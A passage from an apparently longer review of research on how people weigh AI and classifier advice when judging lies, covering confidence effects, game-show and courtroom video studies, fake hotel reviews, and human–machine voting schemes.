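| 10 to 19 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| 20 to 29 | 15.6 | 5.4 | 9.3 | 5.6 |
| 30 to 39 | 19.6 | 7.6 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| 40 to 50 | 31.1 | 8.4 | 20.7 | 5.7 |

The pull grows from zero to 31 points with the poor AI and to 21 with the good one. The shift stays between 5 and 8 points, with no trend. Each of the ten shifts is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

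The researchers also found no evidence that the shift changed with confidence. They tested this through the average deviation, combining both verdicts, and the F statistic was 0.46. It should be around 1 if there is no effect.

The shift therefore supports the idea that people resist accusations, but not that they resist confident accusations more than hesitant ones. Only the pull grows with the AI's confidence, and it weakens confident verdicts of "truth" as much as confident accusations.

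Loconte and colleagues write that they did not fully replicate truth bias, because when the AI was confident that statements were honest, judges rated them as less truthful than the AI did. The split suggests that the bias was present but hidden, because for confident verdicts of "truth" the pull to the middle was larger than the shift towards truth.

The researchers also analysed the size of the deviations regardless of direction. Between the lowest and highest levels of confidence, the average size grew by about 13 points for accusations but by less than 2 for verdicts of "truth". A constant shift in the ratings would produce this difference even without special resistance to confident accusations. At the highest level, the pull averages about 26 points across the two AIs, so a 7-point shift makes the deviation 33 points for accusations and 19 for verdicts of "truth". At the lowest level,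 ratings are scattered on both sides of the AI's score, and the reported spreads imply an average deviation of 18 to 20 points for either verdict, so the increase is large only for accusations.

### Confident accusations still made judges more suspicious

A judge's rating equals the AI's score plus the deviation. If the AI's score is taken as the middle of each confidence range, the average rating after an accusation by the good AI falls from about +3 at the lowest confidence level to −19 at the highest. With the poor AI, it falls from about +1 to −6. As the AI's confidence grew, judges' ratings moved further from its score, but judges also became more inclined to think that the writer was lying.

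Most judges accepted even the AI's most confident accusations of lying. The ratings differed from the AI's score by a median of 20 points with the good AI and 31 with the poor one. Since the AI's score was −40 or lower in these cases, at least half of the ratings in each group must have been on the "lie" side of the slider.

Judges discounted high confidence. At the highest confidence level, the AI's scores for "truth" and "lie" were about 90 points apart, while the judges' average ratings were 49 points apart with the good AI and 28 with the poor one. At the lowest level, both gaps were about 10 points. With the poor AI, ratings barely changed between the two highest levels, perhaps because judges distrusted such high confidence scores from an unreliable program. This happened with both verdicts, so it isn't evidence that judges were especially reluctant to accept accusations.

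Loconte and colleagues contrast their result with research in which a confident AI makes people more confident. *As Confidence Aligns* found that people's confidence in themselves tends to move towards the confidence an AI displays, and that the effect can last after the AI is no longer involved. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. These findings may not conflict with the lie-detection experiment, where average ratings also moved further from the undecided midpoint when the AI was confident, though not as far as the AI's scores did.

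### Measuring how far advice moves people

Deviation can't show how much an AI influenced a judge, because it doesn't include the judge's original opinion. Suppose the AI's score is −45 and two judges both give a rating of −15. One would have given +25 without the AI, so the advice moved this judge 40 points. The other would have given −15 anyway and ignored it. Their deviations are the same. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) describes this problem and uses a measure called weight of advice instead. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives the formula:

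weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

The weight is 0 for a judge who ignores the advice and 1 for a judge who adopts it completely. The first judge's weight is 0.57 (−40 / −70), and the second's is 0.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards advice that seemed poor and 48% of the way towards advice that seemed good. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, people gave an AI's recommendation an average weight of 0.41, counting those who didn't change their choice.

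Loconte and colleagues didn't collect first ratings, so nobody can calculate this weight for their judges. As a rough substitute, a straight line fitted to the average ratings rises by 0.37 points for every point on the poor AI's slider and by 0.56 for every point on the good AI's. The second figure may slightly overstate the AI's influence, because the good AI was usually right and judges may have spotted some lies themselves. Both values are fairly ordinary for people taking advice, so they don't suggest an unusual aversion to AI lie detectors.

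An average deviation can combine people who copy the advice with people who ignore it. The median deviations from very confident accusations are well below the averages (20 versus 26 for the good AI, 31 versus 40 for the poor one), so some judges deviated much more than most. Asking judges for a rating before and after the advice would show who changed their mind, and whether confident accusations really influence judges less than confident verdicts of "truth".

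### When discounting confidence is correct

The AI's confidence didn't indicate whether its verdict was right, because the researchers assigned confidence levels at random and left them unchanged when they reversed a verdict. A score of −45 was therefore as likely to be wrong as a score of −5. A real classifier's confidence can indicate accuracy, and Kleinberg and Verschuere's classifier was right more often when its score was far from the middle.

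A score of −45 corresponds to a 95% probability of a lie, which is far too confident for an AI that is right 54% of the time. With equal numbers of lies and truths, a well-calibrated score from this AI would be about −4 when it judges a statement to be a lie. Judges should therefore have moved its most confident verdicts about 41 points towards the middle. They moved them 31 points, so they trusted this AI's confidence too much.

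The good AI's verdicts deserved a rating about 39 points from the midpoint at every level of confidence. Judges should have left its very confident scores almost unchanged and moved much further than the AI when it was hesitant. Instead, they weakened the strong verdicts by 21 points and didn't strengthen the weakest ones. The word "incorrectly" in the title therefore fits the good AI but not the poor one. (Judges knew how accurate their AI was overall, but they couldn't have known that its confidence was meaningless.)

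### Thinking that people do better

After the task, judges compared the AI's performance with their own and with the average person's, on a scale where higher numbers favoured the human. Judges with the poor AI gave average ratings of 6.5 when comparing it with themselves and 6.7 when comparing it with the average person. Even judges whose AI was right 89% of the time slightly favoured the human, with average ratings of 6.0 and 6.1. People usually get about 54% of such judgements right.

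Judges who thought they were better than the AI tended to deviate from it more (correlation 0.34), as did those who thought the average person was better (0.29). According to the published abstract by Loconte and colleagues, this overestimation of human ability partly explains why people resist highly confident predictions. It's a plausible reason to give an AI less weight, which would increase the pull to the middle. But the correlations are modest, and judges answered these questions after rating all the statements. Someone who had just disagreed with the AI ten times might have concluded that people are better at the task.

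Adding these beliefs to the main analysis hardly changed the results. This doesn't count against the explanation, because the analysis allowed a belief to raise or lower all of a person's deviations together, but not to change how strongly that person responded to the AI's confidence.

Their other explanation is that people presume honesty and worry about the social consequences of a false accusation. Either tendency could produce the constant shift of 7 points. The experiment tests the worry only weakly, because an accusation had no consequences for the writer. If judges had worried more as accusations grew more confident, the shift should have grown too.

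### The excluded judges

The researchers recruited 493 people and excluded 120, almost a quarter. Sixty-six failed to place a slider as instructed, 52 could not pick out the AI's accuracy from six options afterwards, and two gave suspiciously repetitive answers. This left 373 judges, fewer than the 454 the researchers had calculated they needed.

One result depends on these exclusions. Loconte and colleagues emphasise a three-way interaction between accuracy, confidence and verdict, which means that the pull to the middle grew faster with the poor AI than with the good one. Its F statistic was 4.18 among the 373 judges but fell to 2.88 when the researchers restored the others, which was no longer significant at their threshold of 0.01. (It would still pass the more common threshold of 0.05.)

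Some weakening is natural, since people who don't remember how accurate the AI was can hardly adjust to it. But excluding them is risky, because the AI's accuracy is what differed between the groups, and the people who remain in each group may no longer be comparable. The difference between the two AIs in how fast the pull grows is therefore less certain than the growth itself. With all 493 people included, the pull still increased strongly with the AI's confidence (F = 193), and the shift towards truth still didn't change significantly (F = 0.85).

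## Spoken statements: a game show and courtroom clips

In all the experiments on advice so far, people judged written statements, and none of the researchers varied when the advice arrived. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) used television clips of people trying to persuade each other to share a large sum of money. Some viewers saw an algorithm's prediction before the clip and others after it.

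### Split or steal

The game show clips come from *Golden Balls*, a British show that ran from 2007 to 2009. In the last round, two contestants talk for about 20 seconds and then secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, they share the jackpot, which averaged more than £13,000. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything. If both steal, neither gets anything. A contestant therefore never earns less by stealing than by splitting, and benefits from persuading the other to split.

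More than 83% of these conversations include a statement about intending to split, yet 46% of contestants stole. Their choices show who kept their word, so no one has to infer it from a verdict or a confession. But stealing doesn't always mean a contestant lied, because some may have decided only after talking and others hadn't promised much. Averages in a working paper with the same title (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2023) imply that at most 30% of those who stole had explicitly and unconditionally promised to split.

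The researchers had clips of 430 contestants. In the first experiment, 615 people watched 20 clips each and used a slider from 0 to 100 to estimate how likely it was that the contestant had stolen. (Some viewers estimated the chance of splitting instead.)

Viewers could win $5 for one of their estimates, under a rule that rewarded honest answers. The computer drew a random number from 1 to 100. If the number was no higher than the viewer's estimate, the viewer won the $5 only if the contestant had stolen. If it was higher, the viewer entered a lottery with a percentage chance of winning equal to the number drawn. Somebody who thinks there is a 60% chance that the contestant stole should answer 60. If they answer 80 and the computer draws 70, they get a bet they think has a 60% chance of winning instead of a lottery with a 70% chance.

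### What viewers missed

Viewers were right 53.5% of the time, with an AUC of 0.53. Always answering "split" would have done about as well. Viewers recognised roughly 60% of the contestants who split and 45% of those who stole, close to the rates Bond and DePaulo found for truths and lies. A group that learned the contestant's real choice after every guess did no better.

The algorithm consisted of 100 small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs included software measurements of each contestant's facial expressions, gaze, pitch and loudness. The other inputs were the number of words, how positive they were, any promises to split, the contestant's age and gender, and the size of the jackpot. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy trained the algorithm on 302 clips and tested it on the other 128, with no contestant in both sets.

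The algorithm was right about 65.6% of the test clips, with an AUC of 0.71. Always answering "split" would have been right 57% of the time, which is the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for the algorithm's accuracy (57% to 73%). The AUC is better evidence that the algorithm had learned something useful. Its probabilities were also realistic, since the actual rate of stealing rose by about 0.96 percentage points on average for each point its estimate rose. For viewers' estimates the figure was only 0.10 points, so even large differences in their slider ratings corresponded to small differences in how often contestants stole.

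Some of the algorithm's success did not come from detecting lies. The jackpot was its most influential input. Age was also important because older contestants stole less, so the algorithm was partly predicting what sort of person steals. Picture quality had almost as much influence as how often a contestant looked left, which suggests that the algorithm may also have learned quirks of the recordings.

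A simpler model did nearly as well with only five inputs: age, apparent happiness, looking left, and explicit and implicit promises. Its AUC was 0.70, with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.79.

Viewers hardly used two of the best clues to whether a player would steal, explicit promises and age. In the working paper's regressions, explicit promises had a coefficient of −0.102 for actual stealing but −0.004 for viewers' estimates. For age, the coefficients were −0.108 and −0.006. Hartwig and Bond had concluded that people mostly fail to detect lies because the cues are weak, but these viewers also overlooked some cues that worked, perhaps because they assumed that anyone would promise to split.

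Another 240 people watched the clips without sound. They were right 49.75% of the time, with an AUC of 0.49, which fits Bond and DePaulo's finding that judges of silent video perform at about chance. What little viewers could tell therefore depended on hearing the contestants. Nobody read a transcript or listened without the picture, so the experiment can't show whether the words or the voice helped, or whether seeing the face added anything. The algorithm's results don't separate these contributions either, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy don't report a version that used words alone. The five-input model kept two facial measurements and no vocal ones, but that doesn't show how much the face contributed to its accuracy.

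### A flag before or after the clip

In the second experiment, 597 new viewers watched the same 20 clips. For eight of these, the algorithm had calculated a chance above 70% for one of the two outcomes, stealing or splitting. Viewers in two of the three groups saw flags on four of those eight clips. Two flags indicated a "very high" chance of stealing and two a "very low" chance. Three of the four flags were correct, but viewers didn't know how accurate the algorithm was.

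One group saw the flag before the clip. A second group watched the clip, thought about their answer, and saw the flag on the next screen, where they gave their estimate. The third group saw no flags.

| | No flags | Flag before | Flag after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very low" clips | 37.4% | 26.7% | 36.3% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very high" clips | 43.7% | 64.7% | 52.5% |
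| Correct on "very low" clips | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Correct on "very high" clips | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| Correct on clips without a flag | 55.0% | 58.1% | 55.6% |

Without flags, viewers' estimates for the two kinds of clip differed by about 6 points. The difference grew to 38 points when the flag came first but only to 16 when it came afterwards.

The group that saw flags first was also about three points more accurate on the other clips, even before it saw any flags, so its members probably happened to be slightly better at the task. After adjusting for this, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy estimate that early flags raised accuracy by 6 points for "very low" clips and 14 points for "very high" ones. Late flags raised it by 4 and 3 points, and neither gain was significant. Early flags did significantly better than late ones only for the "very high" clips.

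Early "very high" flags raised viewers' estimates by 21 points, while early "very low" flags lowered them by 11. Viewers therefore showed no sign of the reluctance to accept accusations that von Schenk and colleagues and Loconte and colleagues describe. One reason may be that they were guessing about an old television programme and couldn't harm anyone by suspecting a contestant. Their estimates had also started below 50 for both kinds of clip, which left more room to move up than down.

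### Why timing might matter

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Viewers who see the flag first can watch for signs that it is right, while those who have already formed an opinion give the flag less weight.

Viewers' own explanations fit this account. When the flag came first, 31% said they trusted the algorithm and 40% said they combined its prediction with their own view. When it came afterwards, those shares were 13% and 22%, and 40% said they relied on their own view alone. Both groups thought the flags were right about 60% of the time, so a higher opinion of the algorithm doesn't explain why early flags worked better. People didn't use early flags to save effort either, since both groups spent about the same time on each clip (36.5 and 38.2 seconds).

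But people may not know why they gave an answer, and the experiment didn't measure what they looked for in the clips. The late-flag group also had instructions to think about their answer before the flag appeared, so the order wasn't the only difference between the groups. Without those instructions, they might have followed the flag more closely.

In a separate experiment in the working paper, the flag appeared together with the clip. Viewers' estimates for the two kinds of flagged clip differed by about 34 points, nearly as much as with early flags. The comparison is rough because all the flags in that experiment were correct, but it suggests that viewers mainly need the flag while they are watching. Some participants could also let the algorithm make the predictions for the flagged clips for free, and 53.5% did. By comparison, 31% of von Schenk and colleagues' judges paid for a prediction.

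Serra-Garcia and Gneezy think timing could explain why people follow algorithms in some studies and ignore them in others. They sorted 13 earlier studies by when the advice came. All nine with early advice found an effect, while the four with late advice, including Kleinberg and Verschuere's, found little or none. But the studies ranged from brain scans to restaurant inspections, and many other differences could be responsible. Von Schenk and colleagues' buyers don't fit the pattern, because they received the prediction after reading the statement and still nearly always followed it.

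### Clips from real trials

Researchers who want to study lies with more serious consequences have often used the 121 video clips introduced in *Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data* (Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues, 2015). The clips come from public recordings, mostly of trials, and contain 66 words on average.

The labels depend on how each case ended. If a court found a defendant guilty, clips of that person denying the crime counted as deceptive, as did testimony in that person's favour. Statements that the police had verified and statements by people whom the courts had exonerated counted as truthful.

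A guilty verdict doesn't show that a defendant lied in any particular clip. In *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data*, Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues therefore grouped the clips by speaker and tried to predict whether each person was deceptive overall. There were 59 speakers, 24 deceptive and 35 truthful, so always answering "truthful" would be right 59% of the time. The researchers cross-validated the classifiers, testing them on one speaker at a time.

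The fully automatic systems used software to transcribe the speech and measure facial movements. For the semi-automatic systems, people transcribed the speech and noted gestures such as scowls, raised eyebrows and hand movements. Three people also judged the speakers from a transcript, from sound, from silent video and from the full video.

| Material | People, average | Fully automatic | Semi-automatic |
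| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words alone | 64.1% | 71.8% | 64.4% |
| Sound | 69.2% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Silent video | 69.2% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Everything | 71.8% | 72.9% | 75.7% |

(People in the sound row could hear the words. The systems used only pitch and the lengths of speech and pauses.)

For the fully automatic system, adding voice and face to the words raised accuracy by only about one point, or less than one speaker in 59. The face seems far more useful when people note the gestures. Those gestures alone gave 80.8% accuracy, and adding pitch and pauses raised it to 83.05%, the paper's main result. Including words as well lowered it to 75.7%.

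That 83.05% is probably too high, because it was the best result from 24 combinations of inputs and classifiers, all tested on the same 59 speakers. The coding of gestures was also partly subjective. Two people who coded 56 of the clips agreed on gaze direction only 55% of the time. Several of the trials were famous, so a coder who recognised a defendant might have known the verdict.

People seem to have gained about five points from the voice and nearly eight from the voice and face together. This would be a better result for silent video than Bond and DePaulo's average or the muted game-show clips would suggest. But the scores are hard to reconcile with the description of the experiment. Each is a whole number of thirteenths (69.23% is 9 out of 13, and 76.92% is 10 out of 13). With 59 speakers, the nearest possible scores are 69.49% and 76.27%. If the human scores cover only 13 speakers,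 a single verdict changes a judge's accuracy by almost eight points. The differences between the rows and the automatic system's one-point lead over people would then mean very little.

### What a courtroom classifier may have learned

Even with all 59 speakers, the sample is very small. An accuracy of 72.9% has a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 83%, and always answering "truthful" would give 59% accuracy, just below that range.

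The labels create a more basic problem. Jurors watch how people behave in court, so a classifier trained on verdicts could learn what makes jurors disbelieve somebody. If it agrees with a wrong verdict, that counts as a correct answer.

Many of the deceptive speakers were defendants denying a crime, while many of the truthful ones were witnesses describing what had happened. Şen and colleagues found that "not" was the word most strongly associated with deception and that "no" also ranked high, but an innocent defendant would use those words too. Some of the truthful statements came from the website of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, so the classifier could also have relied on differences in the recordings.

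Other researchers have reported accuracy as high as 97% on these clips. Many speakers appear in more than one clip, and some researchers put clips of the same person in both the training and test data. A classifier can then recognise the speaker and repeat the label it has already seen, without detecting any sign of lying. Wu, Singh and colleagues warned about this in *Deception Detection in Videos* in 2017. According to Şen and colleagues, the study that reported 97% and another that reported 84% both appear to have made this mistake. A third system, which reached 96%, combined neural networks with gestures noted by people, and its developers acknowledged that it might have learned peculiarities of such a small collection.

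## Explained advice and independent votes on hotel reviews

Classifiers are unusually good at spotting fake hotel reviews, while people find them about as hard to spot as any other lie. In Lai and Tan (2019), *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, a classifier was right 87% of the time and unaided readers 51%. A reader therefore had more to gain from following it than from any other real classifier described so far. Researchers have used these reviews to test two ways of using a classifier better: explaining its verdicts to the reader, and hiding them so that the reader's judgement and the classifier's count as separate votes.

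### Reviews written without a stay

Lai and Tan's collection contains 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half are genuine reviews from the travel website TripAdvisor, and paid online workers wrote the other half. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) collected the first 800 reviews, all positive, for *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. Each worker saw a hotel's name and website and had to imagine working in its marketing department for a boss who wanted a fake guest review. The workers earned a dollar each and took about eight minutes on average. The genuine reviews gave five stars to the same hotels and had similar lengths, so neither the hotel nor the length reveals which reviews are fake.

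However, the workers who wrote the fake reviews had not stayed at the hotels. Genuine reviews contain more words such as "bathroom" and "location", while the fakes more often mention why the writer travelled and with whom. One fake describes an anniversary trip with a husband, a beautiful room, attentive staff and good shopping nearby, which are all details someone could invent without visiting the hotel. A classifier can learn to separate people who stayed at a hotel from people who didn't, but it might miss a real guest who lied about enjoying the stay.

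*Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* (2021) measured how much such differences help classifiers, using smartphone reviews. When reviews differed only in honesty, classifiers were right 60% to 70% of the time. Accuracy rose to between 66% and 74% when the honest reviewers owned the phone and the dishonest ones didn't, and to between 84% and 87% when honest and dishonest reviews came from different sources. With both differences present, as in the hotel collection, accuracy was about 88%. Results for phone reviews may not carry over to hotel reviews, but the similarity to Lai and Tan's 87% suggests that much of their classifier's accuracy comes from differences other than honesty.

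Li, Ott and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam*, asked 14 hotel employees to write fake reviews of their own hotel and of a competitor. The employees knew the rooms, and their fakes did not lack spatial detail. A classifier trained on such reviews still distinguished them from guests' reviews 79.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the paid workers' fakes. But it also distinguished the employees' fakes from the workers' fakes 76.2% of the time, so it was evidently learning who had written a review as well as whether the review was honest.

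A classifier that Li and colleagues trained on just the Chicago hotel reviews correctly classified 79.9% of New York hotel reviews and 78.5% of Chicago restaurant reviews, but only 55.0% of doctor reviews.

### What readers did with an explanation

Lai and Tan trained their classifier on 80% of the reviews and used the other 320 to test the classifier and people. The classifier counted words and gave each word a weight towards "genuine" or "deceptive". Each form of help went to a separate group of 80 online workers, who read 20 reviews each after three practice examples. The workers earned five cents per review and two more for each correct answer.

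Some groups saw an explanation without the classifier's verdict. One group saw the ten words with the largest weights highlighted. Another saw darker shading on words with larger weights. A third saw the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one from the training set. The highlighting didn't show whether a word counted towards genuine or fake, since that would have revealed the verdict.

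| Help given to the reader | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 51.1% |
| Highlighted words, shaded words or examples, no verdict | about 54% to 58% |
| Verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and examples | 69.7% |
| Verdict and shaded words | 72.5% |
| Verdict and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Classifier alone | 87% |

(The figures in the second row are estimates, worked back from a later comparison by Berger and colleagues.)

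Highlighting and shading gave a small but significant improvement over no help, while examples did not. That improvement may have come from the practice reviews. One participant noticed that the fake practice review had many highlighted uses of "my" and "I", and looked for the same pattern afterwards. Without such a pattern to look for, readers don't know what to conclude from a highlighted word.

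Explanations helped more when readers could also see the verdict, but mainly by persuading them to follow it. Readers who saw the verdict with shaded words agreed with it 78.7% of the time. Somebody who followed the classifier that often, choosing the occasions at random, would be right about 71% of the time:

0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.71

These readers were right 72.5% of the time, so they were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad. When Lai and Tan shaded words at random, readers still followed the verdict 73.4% of the time, more often than readers who saw the verdict alone. An explanation can therefore make advice more persuasive even when it contains no information.

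Stating the classifier's accuracy had a similar effect. Some groups read a false figure of 70%, 60% or 50%, and all of them followed the verdict more than readers who saw no figure. A classifier that is right half the time is useless for this task, so the readers can't have been using the number properly. Adding that 50% means "correct 5 out of 10 times" made them follow the verdict about ten percentage points less often. Telling people a program's accuracy therefore doesn't always help them decide how far to trust it, and the wording affects how they respond.

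### When people did correct the machine

Seeing a classifier's verdicts hardly changed people's accuracy in Harris's 2019 experiment, which used different hotel reviews. The genuine ones came from Booking.com, which accepts reviews only from people who booked through the site. Three people who had never stayed at the hotels wrote all the fakes. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise the three writers or the website's style, as well as any signs of lying.

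Only 300 of the 3,000 reviews were fake, so always answering "genuine" would have been right 90% of the time. The best classifier made 151 mistakes, an accuracy of 94.9%. Groups of three readers, deciding by majority after seeing the verdicts of two classifiers and the word-category scores, reached 95.1% with 148 mistakes, only three fewer.

The classifier and the readers made nearly the same number of errors, but the types of error differed more. The error ratios Harris reports imply that the classifier missed about 49 fake reviews and labelled about 102 genuine ones as fake, while the readers missed about 30 and mislabelled about 118. The readers were more inclined than the classifier to call a review fake, whereas most judges in other experiments have been more trusting.

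When both classifiers agreed, Harris's readers overruled them correctly 55 times and wrongly only 17 times. By contrast, Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges with a 10-point limit corrected 23 errors and introduced 28. Harris's readers lost most of their gain when the two classifiers disagreed, because they chose the weaker one 64% of the time. Harris estimates that showing only the stronger classifier's verdict would have raised accuracy to 96.5%, assuming the readers otherwise behaved the same way.

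This is some of the best evidence that people can add to a classifier's judgement of honesty. But the fake reviews were easy to recognise, and each review needed three readers.

### Voting instead of advising

An adviser's verdict helps only if the reader knows when to accept it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a method they call a hybrid confirmation tree, which avoids this problem. A person and a machine each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the machine's answer, breaks the tie.

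The researchers reanalysed ten existing datasets, containing more than 41,000 judgements in all, in which some people had judged cases alone and others had judged them with a machine's advice. For each case, they formed every possible pair of unaided judges and worked out what the vote would have decided. They then compared the vote's accuracy with that of people who had received advice.

| Task | Machine's accuracy | Vote's lead over advice, in points | Cases needing a second person |
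| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.6 | 49% |
| Predicting rearrest | 67% | 5.8 | 38% |
| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | 83% | 4.7 | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 | 42% |
| Skin cancer, 109 dermatologists | 80% | 3.3 | 33% |
| True and false headlines | 52% | 3.0 | 48% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 79% | 2.2 | 20% |
| Positive or negative book reviews | 84% | 2.2 | 22% |
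| Colonoscopy, less experienced doctors | 79% | 1.1 | 25% |
| Positive or negative beer reviews | 84% | 0.3 | 30% |

The vote did better in every row, although in four of them the lead could be due to chance (the smaller skin cancer study, headlines, less experienced colonoscopy doctors and beer reviews). Across all ten rows, it was 4.45 points ahead. Only the hotel reviews involve judging whether a writer is lying, as even someone who shares a false headline may believe it.

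The vote did better because advised people rarely changed their minds. When the machine was right and an advised person had first disagreed, that person adopted its answer only 34% of the time. A tie-breaker in the same position agreed with the machine 71% of the time. The vote did worse when the machine was wrong. Advised people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while tie-breakers supported it only 47% of the time. But the machines were right in 77% of all cases, so the vote did better overall.

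The comparison favours the vote in one respect, because the vote included a second person on nearly half the hotel reviews, whereas each advised reader worked alone. A fairer test would compare the vote with pairs of advised readers, or spend the money for the second reader on something else.

### Three comparisons the vote lost

Berger and colleagues also compared the vote with 16 kinds of advice that came with an explanation or, in one case, with the machine's accuracy. The vote was better in 11 comparisons, about equal in two, and worse in three, all of which involved Lai and Tan's hotel reviews.

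| Advice on hotel reviews | Vote compared with advice |
| --- | --- |
| Verdict and stated accuracy | 6.0 points worse |
| Verdict and shaded words | 4.1 points worse |
| Verdict and examples | 1.2 points worse |

The last difference is small enough to be due to chance. The other two are easy to explain. On these reviews the vote was right about 68.5% of the time. A reader could match that by following the machine's verdict on a random three-quarters of them, and these groups followed it more often. The tie-breaker was an unaided reader, and unaided readers were right 51% of the time, little better than chance.

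The vote scored about 11 to 14 points higher than readers who were given explanations without a verdict. This is unsurprising, because the vote used the classifier's verdict, which those readers had not seen.

All these methods were still far less accurate than the classifier alone, so accuracy is not a reason to have people judge these reviews. Berger and colleagues want people involved because a person can be held responsible for a decision, and because laws such as the European AI Act require human oversight for some uses. Their method guarantees that at least one person has independently reached the final answer.

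### When the vote beats the machine

The vote's accuracy depends on how often the people and the machine are right. Let h be the chance that a person is right and m the chance that the machine is right. Suppose that both people are equally accurate and that all three make their mistakes independently. The vote is then correct in three situations:

- The first person and the machine are both right, with probability hm.
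- The first person is right, the machine is wrong and the second person is right, with probability h(1 − m)h.
- The first person is wrong, the machine is right and the second person is right, with probability (1 − h)mh.

Adding these together gives

accuracy = h² + 2hm(1 − h)

For the hotel reviews, h is 0.511 and m is 0.87, so the formula predicts 69.6%. The actual figure was about a point lower.

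To find out when the vote beats the machine, it helps to notice that its answer is always the majority answer of the two people and the machine. (If the first person agrees with the machine, the second person couldn't change the majority.) The vote therefore differs from the machine only when both people would disagree with it. This helps when the machine is wrong and both people are right, with probability (1 − m)h², and does harm when the machine is right and both people are wrong, with probability m(1 − h)². The vote is more accurate than the machine if the first probability is larger:

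(1 − m)h² > m(1 − h)²

Solving for m gives the condition

m < h² / (h² + (1 − h)²)

The right-hand side is the chance that two people who agree with each other are right. So the vote improves on the machine only if two people who agree are more reliable than the machine.

The table applies the formula to three levels of human accuracy. These calculations are new, and Berger and colleagues do not report them. The last column uses the 69% accuracy of Kleinberg and Verschuere's classifier.

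| Each person's accuracy | Machine must be less accurate than | Vote's accuracy with a 69% machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50.0% | 59.5% |
| 54% | 57.9% | 63.4% |
| 68% | 81.9% | 76.3% |

Adding votes from people who are only guessing always makes the result less accurate than a useful machine alone. When each person is right 54% of the time, the usual accuracy of unaided judges, the vote is more accurate than the people but more than five points less accurate than a 69% machine. When each person is right 68% of the time, the vote is more accurate than either the people or the machine. Each person needs to be right about 60% of the time for the vote to improve on the 69% machine, and about 72% of the time for it to improve on the 87% hotel classifier.

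When people rated how detailed or verifiable alibis were, they came close to 68%, but only after researchers averaged many ratings of each alibi. Each "person" in the formula would then have to be a whole panel. Also, the 69% classifier judged short statements about plans, where detail may be less useful. The last row shows what better human judgement could achieve, but nobody has tested this combination.

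Choosing a more skilled tie-breaker can also improve the vote. In five of the ten datasets, pairing the least accurate third of people with a tie-breaker from the most accurate third raised accuracy by 17 points compared with giving them advice. This is promising for hospitals, which have senior doctors, but less so for lie detection, where Bond and DePaulo found that judges differ very little in ability and professionals do no better than anyone else.

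### Mistakes that people and machines share

The formula assumes that the judges make errors independently, which is unlikely if they all respond to detail. People tend to believe detailed statements, and the hotel classifier can learn that genuine reviews contain more detail about rooms and locations. An honest guest who writes two vague sentences may then look like a liar to both people and the classifier. A fake review by a hotel employee, full of correct details, may fool all three, and voting can't correct an error they all share.

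Suppose the two people and the machine are each right 68% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 76% of the time. But if a quarter of the statements are misleading, and each judge is right on only 10% of those and about 87% of the rest, the vote is right 72% of the time, even though each judge's overall accuracy is still 68%. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is also right 68% of the time, and adding the second person doesn't improve accuracy.

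A shared tendency to answer "truthful" causes a similar problem even if people notice different things. Kleinberg and Verschuere's unaided judges caught 24% of lies and recognised 78% of truths, while their classifier caught 76% and recognised 60%. If mistakes are independent within lies and within truths, the vote would recognise 81% of truths but catch only 33% of lies, because both people would usually miss the same lie and outvote the classifier. Its accuracy on an even mix of lies and truths would be 57%, compared with the 60% the formula gives from the judges' and classifier's average accuracies.

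Ott and colleagues found one way to reduce this problem. Three students judged 160 of the hotel reviews and were right 53% to 62% of the time, but they missed most of the fakes. A majority vote was right 58.1% of the time. Counting a review as fake if any of the three students called it fake raised accuracy to 60.6%, and correctly identified 61% of fakes and 60% of genuine reviews. When judges rarely call reviews fake, a single judgement of "fake" can be worth acting on. The vote between people and a machine can be adjusted in the same way by lowering the machine's threshold, so that it labels more statements as lies and one suspicious person is enough to confirm the label.

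*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, examined the effect of shared mistakes on six datasets covering skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and forecasts of political events. The vote beat a majority of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But the machine alone beat the vote on all six datasets, even for rearrest, where it was only slightly more accurate than a person.

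In all six, people agreed with the machine and with each other more than their accuracy alone would predict. In five, people agreed with each other more than with the machine. This weakens the vote's protection against a machine's mistakes, because two people who agree may be making the same mistake. Berger and colleagues show that when both kinds of agreement are high, the vote can't beat both the machine and a human majority at any level of accuracy.

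### Averaging ratings and probabilities

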